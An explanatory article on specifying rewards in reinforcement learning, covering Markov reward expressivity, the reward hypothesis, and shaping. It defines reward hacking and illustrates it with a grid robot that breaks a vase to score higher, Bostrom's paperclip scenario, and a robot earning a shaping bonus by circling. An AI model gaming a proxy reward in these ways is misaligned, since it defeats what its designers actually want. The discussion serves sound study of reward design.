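# Specifying a reward in reinforcement learning: what it fixes and what it leaves open

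## What a reward tells a learner and what it leaves open

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying things and receiving numerical scores for the results. The designer writes a rule that scores behaviour, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The designer does not have to show the program the right behaviour. Engineers use the method to train language models and programs that play board games or control robots.

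The *reward* is a score, and it carries much less information than a demonstration would. Quite different behaviours can earn the same reward, so the number alone does not distinguish behaviour the designer would welcome from behaviour they would object to. Anyone who writes a reward, or judges whether one is good enough, has to deal with this problem.

### The basic terms, on a small grid

The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines the main terms in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The learner, or *agent*, makes the decisions. At each step it receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and chooses an *action*. One step later it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and enters a new state. Everything outside the learner is its environment. Sutton and Barto count the computation of the reward as part of the environment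 even when it runs inside the same machine as the learner, because the reward defines the task and the learner must therefore not be able to change it at will.

A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing actions. The rule may be random, in which case it gives each action a probability in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish:

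$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 every reward counts in full, and below 1 later rewards count for less. The *value* of a state is the return the learner can expect from there if it follows a given policy. A reward therefore covers a single step, while value includes all the rewards that follow. Training aims for a high expected return, so a good policy may accept a low reward now to get higher ones later.

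A robot on a 3 by 3 grid illustrates all of this. It starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite corner, moving one cell at a time up, down, left or right. It receives −1 for every move, with no discount, and the episode ends when it arrives. A vase stands in the centre cell and breaks if the robot drives through it.

```
start    .      .
  .     vase    .
  .      .     goal
```

A shortest path takes four moves, two right and two down, which can be made in six orders. Each path has a return of −4. Four of them cross the centre cell, and the other two follow the edge.

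The vase does not affect the values either. Under an optimal policy, the value of a cell is minus the number of moves left to the goal. The centre and the top-right corner are both two moves from the goal, so both have value −2. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* points out that a task can have many optimal policies, but they always share the same values. Computing the values more accurately will therefore never help anyone choose among those policies.

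The designer of this robot presumably wanted the vase left whole but never wrote that down. That condition is still part of the *intended task*, which is what the designer wants done, including the conditions nobody stated. The *acceptable set* contains all the policies the designer would accept as doing the intended task. Here it contains the two paths round the edge and any random mixture of them, and a patient designer might also accept some slower routes.

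A *proxy reward* is a reward used in training that does not fully capture the intended task. By this definition, −1 per move is a proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the same situation with two functions. The function $r^*$ represents the designer's real preferences between outcomes, and $\hat{r}$ only approximates them. The learner optimises $\hat{r}$ because the real preferences are too complex to specify exactly.

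*Reward hacking*, also known as specification gaming, means scoring higher on the proxy reward while doing worse at the intended task. A tie between six paths is not yet reward hacking. But suppose that early in training the robot steps right, steps back, and then goes round the edge, arriving after six moves with a return of −6 and the vase intact. Later it settles on a four-move path through the centre, which raises its return to −4 but breaks the vase. This is reward hacking, even though no part of the training has malfunctioned.

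Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates the idea with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A user rewards a program for making as many paper clips as possible, and the program turns the whole world into a paper clip factory because the user forgot constraints such as not killing people. As in the grid example, the designer left out a condition, and some higher-scoring behaviour violates it.

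### Scoring an action and naming the right one

A designer who could show the robot a path round the edge would not have this problem. Sutton and Barto distinguish two kinds of feedback at the start of their treatment. *Evaluative feedback* is a score for the action the learner chose, and it leaves open whether some other action would have scored higher or lower. *Instructive feedback* indicates the correct action, whatever the learner did. Reinforcement learning works from evaluative feedback, while supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that come with the right answers, is based on instructive feedback.

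Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, compare the learner to someone looking for mobile phone reception in an unfamiliar place. Each reading measures the signal where the person is standing, but doesn't show where reception is best or even which direction to try next, so the person has to walk around and try some bad spots too. Someone looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory can check each entry on its own and stop on finding the name, whereas whether a spot has the best reception depends on how all the other spots compare.

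How much the two kinds of feedback pin down can be worked out exactly in a case with one situation and three actions, A, B and C. The learner keeps an action score $H$ for each and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{H(a)}}{e^{H(A)} + e^{H(B)} + e^{H(C)}}$$

At the start the three action scores are equal, so each action has probability 1/3. Learning consists of small changes to the scores. The derivation needs one fact, which Sutton and Barto obtain from the quotient rule of calculus. Raising the score of action $a$ changes the probability of action $x$ at the rate

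$$\frac{\partial \pi(x)}{\partial H(a)} = \pi(x)\big(\mathbf{1}[a = x] - \pi(a)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a = x]$ is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 if they differ.

Take instructive feedback first. A teacher supplies the label "A", and training raises the logarithm of A's probability. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the thing inside divided by the thing itself, so the factor $\pi(A)$ cancels:

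$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(A)}{\partial H(a)} = \mathbf{1}[a = A] - \pi(a)$$

When each action has probability 1/3, the push on the three action scores is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), so A's score rises and the other two fall.

Now suppose that the designer gives rewards instead: 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Training raises the expected reward $J = \sum_x \pi(x)\, r(x)$, which starts at 2/3. Substituting the same fact gives

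$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial H(a)} = \sum_x r(x)\,\pi(x)\big(\mathbf{1}[a = x] - \pi(a)\big) = \pi(a)\big(r(a) - J\big)$$

For A this comes to 1/3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1/9. B also gets 1/9, and C gets 1/3 × (0 − 2/3) = −2/9. The average push is therefore (1/9, 1/9, −2/9), which doesn't favor A or B over the other.

In practice a learner does not observe this average, so it tries one action $x$, receives one reward, and changes the score of each action $a$ by the reward times $(\mathbf{1}[a = x] - \pi(a))$.

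| Event | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher gives the label "A" | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Learner tries A, reward 1 | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Learner tries B, reward 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Learner tries C, reward 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the three tries | 1/9 | 1/9 | −2/9 |

The first two rows are identical. A rewarded try at A moves the scores exactly as the label does. The difference is that the label stays "A" whatever the learner does, whereas a reward strengthens whichever of A and B the learner happened to try. (Sutton and Barto's own version of the update first subtracts the average reward so far. That changes the individual rows and usually speeds up learning, but it leaves the average push as it is.)

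The two kinds of feedback also stop changing the policy at different points. With the label, the update approaches zero only as the probability of A approaches 1. With the rewards, $\pi(a)(r(a) - J)$ is zero for every policy that never picks C, whether it always picks A, always picks B or mixes the two, and all of these policies earn 1. Even labels that mark A correct half the time and B the other half specify more than the rewards do, because training on them settles at an even split. The rewards fix how much probability A and B should have together but not how to divide it between them. The division a particular learner reaches depends on its starting point, its algorithm and which actions it happens to try early on.

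The bracket $r(a) - J$, which researchers call the *advantage*, measures how far an action beats the learner's current average. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports a 2017 finding by MacGlashan and colleagues that human trainers tend to reward improvement over what the learner can currently do, so their feedback resembles the advantage more than it resembles $r$. A trainer may praise a performance early on but not praise the same performance a week later, so a designer who records people's praise and treats it as a fixed reward misinterprets it.

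### What is wanted, and how to get it

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises designers to use the reward to communicate what the learner is to achieve, not how. In the chapter's example, a chess program should receive +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for everything else. If the designer also rewards it for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board, the program might find a way to take pieces even if it loses the game. The chapter suggests putting knowledge about how to play elsewhere, for instance in the learner's initial policy or value estimates.

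This advice is sound but takes some care to apply, because the task does not determine where "what" ends and "how" begins. The same chapter describes a robot arm that receives +1 for each object it picks up and places, and a small penalty for jerky motion. If the designer wants smooth motion for its own sake, it is part of the "what" and belongs in the reward, even though it concerns how the arm moves. Similarly, leaving the vase whole is a result the designer cares about, while staying out of the centre cell is only a method of achieving it. The reward should therefore cover everything the designer cares about along the way, as well as the final outcome, but leave out means that the designer would happily see replaced by better ones.

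### Why designers accept so little control

Often nobody can supply labels, even where they might seem safer than a reward that leaves so much open. Barto and Dietterich sort tasks by what people can provide. People read handwriting easily and can produce any number of correct examples, though they cannot say exactly how they do it. Few or no people can play master-level chess or run a national power grid efficiently and without failures, but people can still score an attempt at either task.

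*Reinforcement Learning in Motor Control* (Barto, 2003) describes a neural network that Lipitkas and colleagues trained in 1993 to move a simulated arm from one point to another. The network had to output six numbers, which set the shape of the forces on the joints over time. No one knew the right six numbers for a given start and target, so the network had no labels to learn from, but it was simple to measure where the hand ended up. The reward peaked at 1 when the hand stopped at the target, and it decreased with the hand's distance from the target and its speed when passing it. After a few thousand movements, the network could reach with reasonable accuracy, including between pairs of points it had not practised.

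The network needed that much practice because it had, in effect, to search the possible settings of the six numbers for each pair of start and target. Barto acknowledges that reinforcement learning usually needs more experience than the supervised alternatives because it extracts less information from each attempt. The learner cannot tell from a single score for a whole movement which of the six numbers were responsible for the result. Designers accept this when a single score is the only feedback anyone can provide.

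The other attraction is that a learner free to find its own method may find one that nobody had thought of. The best-known example comes from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. In the second game, it played its 37th move in open space on the fifth line. Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win (Google DeepMind, 2026). According to IT Brew's *where does alphago go now* (2025), AlphaGo estimated that only 1 in 10,000 human players would have played there. A teacher who labelled positions with the moves of strong human players would almost never have supplied that move.

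AlphaGo combined reinforcement learning with neural networks and a search through possible continuations, so the reward for winning does not fully explain its success. It also started from human play. IT Brew quotes David Silver of DeepMind as saying that the program went beyond its human guide. Humans play rare moves too. Google DeepMind gives the same odds of 1 in 10,000 for the 78th move of the fourth game, which Lee played and which helped him win. The case supports a fairly modest but important conclusion, that a reward for winning leaves room for good moves outside human habit, while training on human moves alone discourages them.

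This freedom is unusually safe in Go. The rules fully define a win, and the designers had no unwritten wishes about how the stones should lie at the end, so they could welcome any legal way of winning. The robot on the grid has the same freedom, but its reward may omit something its designer wants, so a solution the designer had not thought of may be a path through the vase.

### Two jobs for one number

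Sutton and Barto write that the success of a reinforcement learning project depends on how well the reward frames the designer's goal and how well it assesses progress towards that goal. The reward defines the task by determining which policies are best. It also guides learning, because it is the only feedback the learner has while its policy is still bad. A reward can define the task well but fail to guide learning, or the reverse.

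The definition can go wrong even on the grid without the vase. Suppose the designer replaces −1 per move with +1 for arriving and nothing otherwise, and sets no discount and no time limit. The reward still separates arriving from never arriving, but every path that arrives now returns 1, whether it takes four moves or four thousand. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has an exercise on this problem, in which a designer gives a maze-running robot +1 for escaping, sees no improvement, and has to ask whether the reward captured the goal. If the goal was a quick escape, it did not. Murphy gives a similar example with a line of cells and a reward of 1 at one end. Without discounting, stepping towards the goal and stepping away from it have equal value for a learner in the middle cell, because it can still reach the goal eventually.

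Discounting fixes this by making shorter paths earn more. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a four-move path on the grid earns 0.9³, or about 0.73, and a six-move path earns 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The original reward of −1 per move also favors shorter paths. The six shortest paths still tie under both schemes, so the vase has to be addressed separately, as does any other condition the reward leaves out.

A correct reward can still give a learner little guidance. On a 3 by 3 grid, a robot that moves at random soon reaches the goal. On a very large grid, it might wander for an enormous number of moves before receiving its first +1, and until then it would have no evidence that any action was better than another. Murphy calls this the problem of *sparse reward*. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) notes that countless reward functions lead to the same best behaviour, but the choice among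 them strongly affects how fast a learner learns it.

A glider experiment that Sutton and Barto describe shows that a reward can define a task well and still fail to teach it. Reddy, Celani, Sejnowski and Vergassola wanted a simulated glider to learn to gain height in rising columns of warm air, as birds do. They first tried the obvious reward, which was the altitude gained, given at the end of each episode, with a large penalty for touching the ground and zero at all other times. The glider learned nothing useful from this reward in episodes of realistic length. Each episode lasted two and a half minutes with a decision every second, so a single number had to cover about 150 decisions. After some experimenting, the team found that learning went best with a reward given at every step that combined the speed of the rising air with its acceleration. With that reward, learning settled after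 a few hundred episodes, and the trained glider climbed in a spiral inside the rising column.

The team used the wind reward only to train the glider and still judged it by the height it gained. The reward was a deliberate proxy, and Sutton and Barto argue that such proxies can be the right choice. When a learner has limited time, computing power or information, a reward that differs from the designer's goal sometimes brings it closer to that goal than rewarding the goal directly would. Their example from nature is taste. Animals cannot directly detect the nutritional value of most foods, so evolution equipped them to seek certain flavours instead. This works tolerably well, though Sutton and Barto concede that it can do harm in surroundings unlike those in which it evolved.

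A bonus for progress, such as the wind reward, can therefore both speed up learning and change the task. To notice the change, a designer needs a statement of the task that doesn't depend on the bonus, such as altitude for the glider. The *reward hypothesis* holds that a reward can provide such a statement for anything we would call a goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines this claim, including the case where a designer has the goal and a separate agent does the learning.

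## Stating the task and checking that a reward can express it

A designer can decide which behaviours are acceptable before writing a reward, and then check the reward against that decision. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates these steps with a thought experiment about a designer, Alice, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward he receives. Alice first has to work out what task she has in mind, and then find a reward that leads Bob to do it. If she skips the first step and defines the task as maximising the reward, she cannot discover that the reward is wrong.

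### Three ways to state a task

The instruction "reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best policy but doesn't rank the others. Abel and colleagues consider a 4 by 3 grid from a textbook by Russell and Norvig, with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. A robot that drives straight into the fire and one that stays at the start forever both fail to take the fastest route, so the instruction doesn't rank one above the other. The person setting the task would presumably care which one they got, since a learner may never find the best policy.

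She has three richer options. She could name a *set of acceptable policies*, which sorts every policy into good or bad. She could give an *ordering of policies*, which allows more than two grades and lets her leave some policies unranked. Or she could give an *ordering of trajectories*, which ranks sequences of states and actions. A trajectory ordering can express a task like reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a subgoal in under twenty.

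Abel and colleagues limit their analysis to policies that always choose the same action in the same state, and to *Markov* rewards, the standard kind in reinforcement learning. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action taken and the next state.

### When a reward realises an acceptable set

A reward *realises* a task when the values it produces rank the policies as the task requires. Abel and colleagues measure each policy's value from the start state and give two possible conditions for an acceptable set:

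- *Equal*: all acceptable policies have the same value, and every unacceptable policy has a lower one.
- *Range*: every acceptable policy has a higher value than every unacceptable one, but the acceptable policies may differ among themselves.

Any reward that meets the equal condition also meets the range condition. The reverse fails even with two states, left and right, and two actions, A and B. A policy is a pair of choices, so AB means A on the left and B on the right. Suppose AA, AB and BA are acceptable and BB is not. For simplicity, the learner acts once on the left, then once on the right, and stops, with no discount.

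Each policy's return is the sum of one reward from the left and one from the right. Adding the returns of AA and BB uses each of the four possible rewards once, and so does adding the returns of AB and BA. Whatever the rewards are, therefore,

$$V(AA) + V(BB) = V(AB) + V(BA)$$

If AA, AB and BA all return 5, then BB must also return 5. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unwanted one optimal too.

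The range condition is easy to meet. Give 1 for choosing A in either state and 0 for choosing B:

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| AA | yes | 2 |
| AB | yes | 1 |
| BA | yes | 1 |
| BB | no | 0 |

A learner that maximises this reward chooses AA, and one that scores a point less still follows an acceptable policy. Alice's only loss is that the reward does not rank the three good policies equally, which may not matter to her.

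The problem arises because the reward for B on the right is the same whatever the learner did on the left. If A and B are equally good on each side, every combination of them is equally good, so the reward cannot express Alice's objection to a combination.

Sometimes the range condition doesn't help either. Suppose Alice wants each action used in exactly one state, so that AB and BA are acceptable and AA and BB are not. By the equation above, the returns of AB and BA add up to the same total as those of AA and BB, so AB and BA cannot both have higher returns than AA and BB. Abel and colleagues point out that no change to the discount rate, or to how actions move the learner between states, lets a reward express this task.

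DeepMind's article on the work, by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) under the same title, gives a more natural example. A robot should go all the way round a grid, clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which its position doesn't show. Including the direction of travel in the state lets the reward depend on it. According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a simple procedure for constructing states, published in 2022, resolves the two-state example. Adding memory makes learning harder, though, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length and the learner has to learn what to do in each.

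A reward also cannot distinguish between two policies that differ only in a state the learner never reaches. Few designers would want it to, but this limit means that if the acceptable set includes one such policy, it should include the other too.

### Finding the reward, or proving that none exists

For a small task, Alice doesn't have to guess. Abel and colleagues give a procedure that either returns a suitable reward or establishes that there isn't one. It uses *visit counts*, which record how often, on average and after discounting, a policy takes each action in each state:

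$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = p_0 + \gamma p_1 + \gamma^2 p_2 + \cdots \qquad\qquad V(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that a learner following the policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ after $t$ steps and takes action $a$ there. The visit counts depend on the policy and the environment, so Alice can compute them before choosing any reward. Every requirement on the values then becomes a linear equation or inequality in the unknown rewards, which standard linear programming software can solve. For the equal condition the steps are:

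1. Compute the visit counts of every acceptable policy.
2. Do the same for the *fringe*, which contains each unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and each fringe policy to fall short of it by at least a margin $\epsilon$.
4. Find the rewards that make $\epsilon$ as large as possible. If it is above zero, those rewards realise the set. If it isn't, no reward does.

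Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the margin by ten, so in practice someone has to cap the rewards. In the two-state example, the fringe contains only BB, and the equation forces its value to match the others, so the margin is zero.

Alice can ignore the unacceptable policies beyond the fringe because a learner can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, improving at each change. No such path can leave the acceptable set, because its first step outside would land on a fringe policy, which is worse. The optimal policy is therefore in the set. A path that starts outside the set must cross the fringe to reach it, so its starting policy is no better than a fringe policy.

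To measure how often tasks are inexpressible, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states, three actions, a discount rate of 0.95 and two acceptable policies per set. They ran the procedure on 200 sets for each setting, varying the numbers of states and actions, the discount rate, the size of the set, the randomness of the environment, and how much the acceptable policies differed. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward that realised them. Rewards met the range condition clearly more often than the equal condition. The expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became more different, which fits the two-state example, since dissimilar policies can combine into more unwanted behaviours. They warn that the trends may be specific to their environments. Random sets are also unlike the tasks people choose, whose acceptable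 policies usually share a purpose, so the results don't show how often designers will meet the problem in practice.

In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues returned to the grid with the fire and made the robot slip sideways on 35 per cent of its moves. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious, steering in a safe direction next to the fire and relying on slips to make progress. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, trained for 250 episodes of ten steps, either on a reward from the procedure or on the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, with 50 repeats. On the procedure's reward it quickly matched one of the two policies, and on the usual reward it levelled off slightly short of a match. This doesn't make the usual reward worse, because Abel and colleagues measured similarity to the two policies used to design the procedure's reward, and they say that the two rewards convey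 different objectives.

### The robot and the vase

On the 3 by 3 grid from the previous section, the task is to arrive quickly and leave the vase intact. The acceptable set contains every policy that follows one of the two four-move paths around the edge from the start, regardless of what the policy would do in cells it never enters.

One reward that realises this set is −1 per move and a further −10 for entering the centre cell. Both edge paths return −4, the best path through the centre returns −14, and a robot that never arrives loses points without limit. The equal condition therefore holds. It would also hold with a penalty of 0.01, because the best path through the centre would then return −4.01.

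The size of the penalty matters when imperfect behaviours must also be ranked. Suppose the designer wants an ordering of trajectories in which any route that spares the vase and arrives within ten moves ranks above any route that breaks it. The slowest of these vase-sparing routes returns −10. The four-move path through the centre breaks the vase and must return less than −10, so the penalty has to exceed 6. With a penalty of 1, the reward still passes the test for the acceptable set, but it ranks breaking the vase in four moves (−5) above sparing it in six (−6).

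A reward that works in one environment can fail in another. If breaking the vase carries a penalty of 10, a robot on a slippery floor will accept a 5 per cent risk of breaking it to save two moves, because that risk loses it only half a point on average. Abel and colleagues prove a related result about rewards that depend only on the state. In one environment, action A keeps the learner in its present state and B moves it to the other; in a second environment, the effects are swapped. The task is to choose A on the left and B on the right. In the first environment, this brings the learner to the left and keeps it there, so a reward for being on the left works. In the second, the learner ends up on the right, so it needs a reward for being on the right. A designer who doesn't know which environment the learner will face therefore can't write one such reward for both.

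### The reward hypothesis and its five axioms

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal, though examples like going round the grid in either direction seem to refute it. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney start from preferences between outcomes. An outcome is a whole history of observations and actions, or a gamble between several histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, the designer always prefers its outcomes. They prove that a Markov reward can represent the designer's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms.

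| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two outcomes, the designer prefers one or is indifferent | Two values with no common measure |
| Transitivity | Someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z | Preferences that go in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third outcome, at the same odds, leaves the preference between them unchanged | A limit on the average rate of breakages |
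| Continuity | If Y lies between X and Z, some gamble on X and Z is exactly as good as Y | Never risking the vase, however many moves that would save |
| Temporal $\gamma$-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference by a factor from 0 to 1 | Using each action in exactly one state |

The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic theory of rational choice, and they guarantee a utility for each whole history. A designer could turn that into a reward by paying the change in utility after every step, but this reward might depend on everything that had happened so far. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. It makes the utility $u$ of a step $t$ followed by a history $h$ equal to $r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$, so that for any two histories $h$ and $h'$

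$$u(t \cdot h) - u(t \cdot h') = \gamma(t)\,\big(u(h) - u(h')\big)$$

The failed two-state task has no such factor. Alice prefers B on the right after A on the left, but prefers A on the right after B on the left. The earlier step reverses her preference, which would require a negative $\gamma$ for one of the two steps.

A reasonable-looking goal can violate independence. Suppose the robot may break the vase in at most 1 run in 100 and should otherwise be as fast as possible. It must prefer a slow, safe route to a fast one that breaks the vase in 2 per cent of runs. Now suppose a fair coin decides before each run whether the robot takes the route being compared or a third route, which is safe. The fast option then breaks the vase in only 1 per cent of runs, so it is allowed and, being faster, preferred. The preference has reversed, although both options changed in the same way. *Settling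 the Reward Hypothesis* makes the same point with a four-outcome example, and concludes that goals with constraints of this kind don't always fit its notion of a goal.

Other researchers count such cases against reward instead. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find that a single Markov reward cannot express most tasks with several objectives, most risk-sensitive tasks, or most *modal* tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. The theorem doesn't settle whether a designer should give up the goal or the reward, but it does show which axiom the goal violates, so the designer can ask whether they intended the part that violates it. Someone who set a limit of 1 in 100 may have wanted exactly that limit, or may have wanted a penalty for breaking vases.

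### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a bolder claim, which they distinguish from the reward hypothesis. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They grant that one could produce almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, but argue that a simple reward in a rich environment would produce abilities that nobody rewarded separately. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location.

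Silver and colleagues' best evidence comes from Go. Earlier researchers had worked separately on openings, shape, tactics and endgames, and had found it hard to combine them. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, received a reward of 0 until the last move and then +1 or −1. It learned all of these skills as parts of one way of playing, and the same method worked for chess. Silver and colleagues add that many different rewards would call for much the same abilities, so the route to general intelligence may not depend much on which reward a designer picks. They present this as a conjecture and don't guarantee how much experience a learner would need.

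Even if the conjecture is right, it offers little reassurance to someone specifying a task, because if many rewards produce the same abilities, a capable system is no evidence that its reward was well chosen. Silver and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness and would need the social skill to encourage young children to make less mess. The parents would care how the robot did this, but a measure of cleanliness leaves that out.

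*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) mainly argues against using a single number as the reward, and proposes giving learners a separate score for each objective. Silver and colleagues had written that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums cannot reach some good compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety. With weights that add up to 1, the balanced policy always gets 4, while the better of the other two gets at least 5. No weighting selects the balanced policy, though many designers would prefer it.

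This is a sound objection to weighted sums, but a single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the state keeps track of both scores, the designer can make the final reward the lower of the two, and the balanced policy then gets 4 while the others get nothing. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case with strict priorities, where no amount of one good makes up for any loss of another. No single number can represent these in general. On the grid, a finite penalty protects the vase if there is a deadline, but not if the robot may take unlimited time. Yet a designer should hesitate before asking for a strict priority, because if every move carried a tiny risk to the vase, a robot that always put the vase first would never leave the start.

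The two sides also disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and colleagues treat problems with several objectives as special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is just a list of rewards with one entry. They also argue that unrestricted maximisation of one number is dangerous, and that separate scores let people inspect a trade-off and adjust it later. Separate scores would make a bad trade-off between speed and vases easier to notice, but they would not help a designer who had forgotten the vase, because it would be missing from the list too.

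Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, focus on the completeness axiom. Some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice are incomparable, which is different from being equally good. A reward cannot express this, because any two totals are either equal or one is larger. They recommend being aware of what the axioms exclude and open to other ways of describing goals, without rejecting reward altogether. That seems right. The practical danger is that a designer who has no view on how two values compare, but trains a system on a reward that includes both, still sets a rate of exchange between them.

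Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as one of several languages for describing preferences. They list constraints, strict priorities and temporal logic, which can describe the order of events, as languages that can express more than a Markov reward. They also point out that a single reward value, such as 7, has meaning only through how the whole set of rewards ranks behaviours.

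### A reward that exists and a reward someone can find

These results are mostly about whether a suitable reward exists, but a designer needs to know what that reward is. The procedure of Abel and colleagues requires an exact description of the environment and a list of acceptable policies. Its running time grows moderately with the length of the list, but the list can be enormous. Even the 3 by 3 grid has 4⁸, or 65,536, policies, because the robot must choose between four directions in each of eight cells. If the reward values must also come from a fixed, finite set, such as 0 and 1, the general problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

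*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* raises a more basic objection to defining goals by behaviour. A designer who could list the acceptable policies for a hard task could run one of them, and would have little need for learning. The paper's own approach avoids this problem by starting from preferences between outcomes, and it also provides an efficient algorithm for constructing the reward. But that algorithm needs preferences that satisfy all five axioms across every gamble, and nobody has written down such preferences for driving a car.

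Vamplew and colleagues make the same point about the squirrel, arguing that describing its behaviour as maximising "survival" does not tell an engineer how to build a reward that would make a machine behave like a squirrel. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further and proposes replacing the reward function with explicit goals and constraints, partly because no known method breaks a sparse-reward problem the size of a Zelda game into manageable parts. For goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind, Silver and colleagues suggest letting people supply the reward by judging what the system does. The designer then needs no formula, but the reward will cover only what the judges notice.

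A designer can still make some use of an acceptable set without listing all of it. In a few minutes, they can write down several acceptable and several unacceptable trajectories, calculate each return, and look for an unacceptable trajectory that scores as high as an acceptable one. On the grid, a reward of −1 per move fails this check if the list includes a path through the centre, because that path returns −4, the same as the paths round the edge. A designer who doesn't think of the vase will leave that path off the list and miss the problem.

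## Rewarding progress without changing which solutions are best

A *sparse* reward, which is zero almost everywhere until the end of the task, can rank behaviours correctly but give the agent very little to learn from, as the glider experiment showed. *Shaping* adds rewards for signs of progress, which turns a sparse reward into a *dense* one that scores nearly every step. These additions can change which behaviour scores best, but a theorem from 1999 identifies a kind that never does.

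### Why a reward at the end teaches slowly

Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes a program that learned to balance a simulated bicycle. At every step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean, and its only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. If it steers a little to one side, then to the other, then back, and falls, the penalty doesn't show which movements caused the fall and which were helping. Averaged over 40 training runs, the program needed about 500 attempts before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds. Randløv also mentions Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which played more than a million games against itself to come close to expert level.

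Learning is not even slower than this because most algorithms build a progress signal of their own. They keep an estimate $V(s)$ of the value of each state. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, they compute an error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

and shift $V(s)$ in the direction of the error. Take the 3 by 3 grid with +1 for arriving, nothing otherwise and a discount rate of 0.9. All estimates start at zero, the robot repeats one four-move path, and for simplicity each update replaces the old estimate completely. On the first run, every error is zero until the last move, which raises the estimate for the cell next to the goal to 1. On the second run, the move into that cell gives an error of 0.9 even though it earns no reward, so the cell before it now has an estimate of 0.9. The third run gives the next cell 0.81, and the fourth gives the start 0.73. If the robot now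 strays off the path and steps back onto it, the error is positive straight away, well before any reward arrives.

On a path of 150 moves, the same process would take 150 runs. Randløv's program shortened it with a fading memory of recent choices, typically with a half-life of about 35 steps, so that one penalty adjusted many choices at once. But neither method helps before the first reward, because there is nothing yet to pass back. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) give the example of balancing a pole on a cart with a penalty only for crashing. All the other positions look equally good until the effect of a crash has passed back to them. If the designer also scores how far the pole leans, the learner quickly gets evidence that tipping over is bad.

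### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

The idea of shaping comes from animal training. In Parr's example, a trainer teaches a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up and finally for bringing them. The trainer watches the dog and stops rewarding the early steps once the dog has learned them. Parr doubts that such constant adjustment is practical with robots and algorithms. An engineer more often writes one fixed bonus and leaves the program to run, so the program can keep earning the bonus for an early step throughout training.

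On the grid with −1 per move, suppose the designer adds +3 for each move that brings the robot nearer to the goal and nothing for a move away. A step nearer now earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the robot gains 1 each time it steps forward and back to the same square. If it does this nine times from the start, it earns 9, more than the 8 it would earn on the shortest path, and it can continue for as long as the episode lasts. Adding a fixed reward for reaching the goal doesn't solve this. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, works through a similar example with 100 points for arriving, where circling still earns more because its total can grow without limit.

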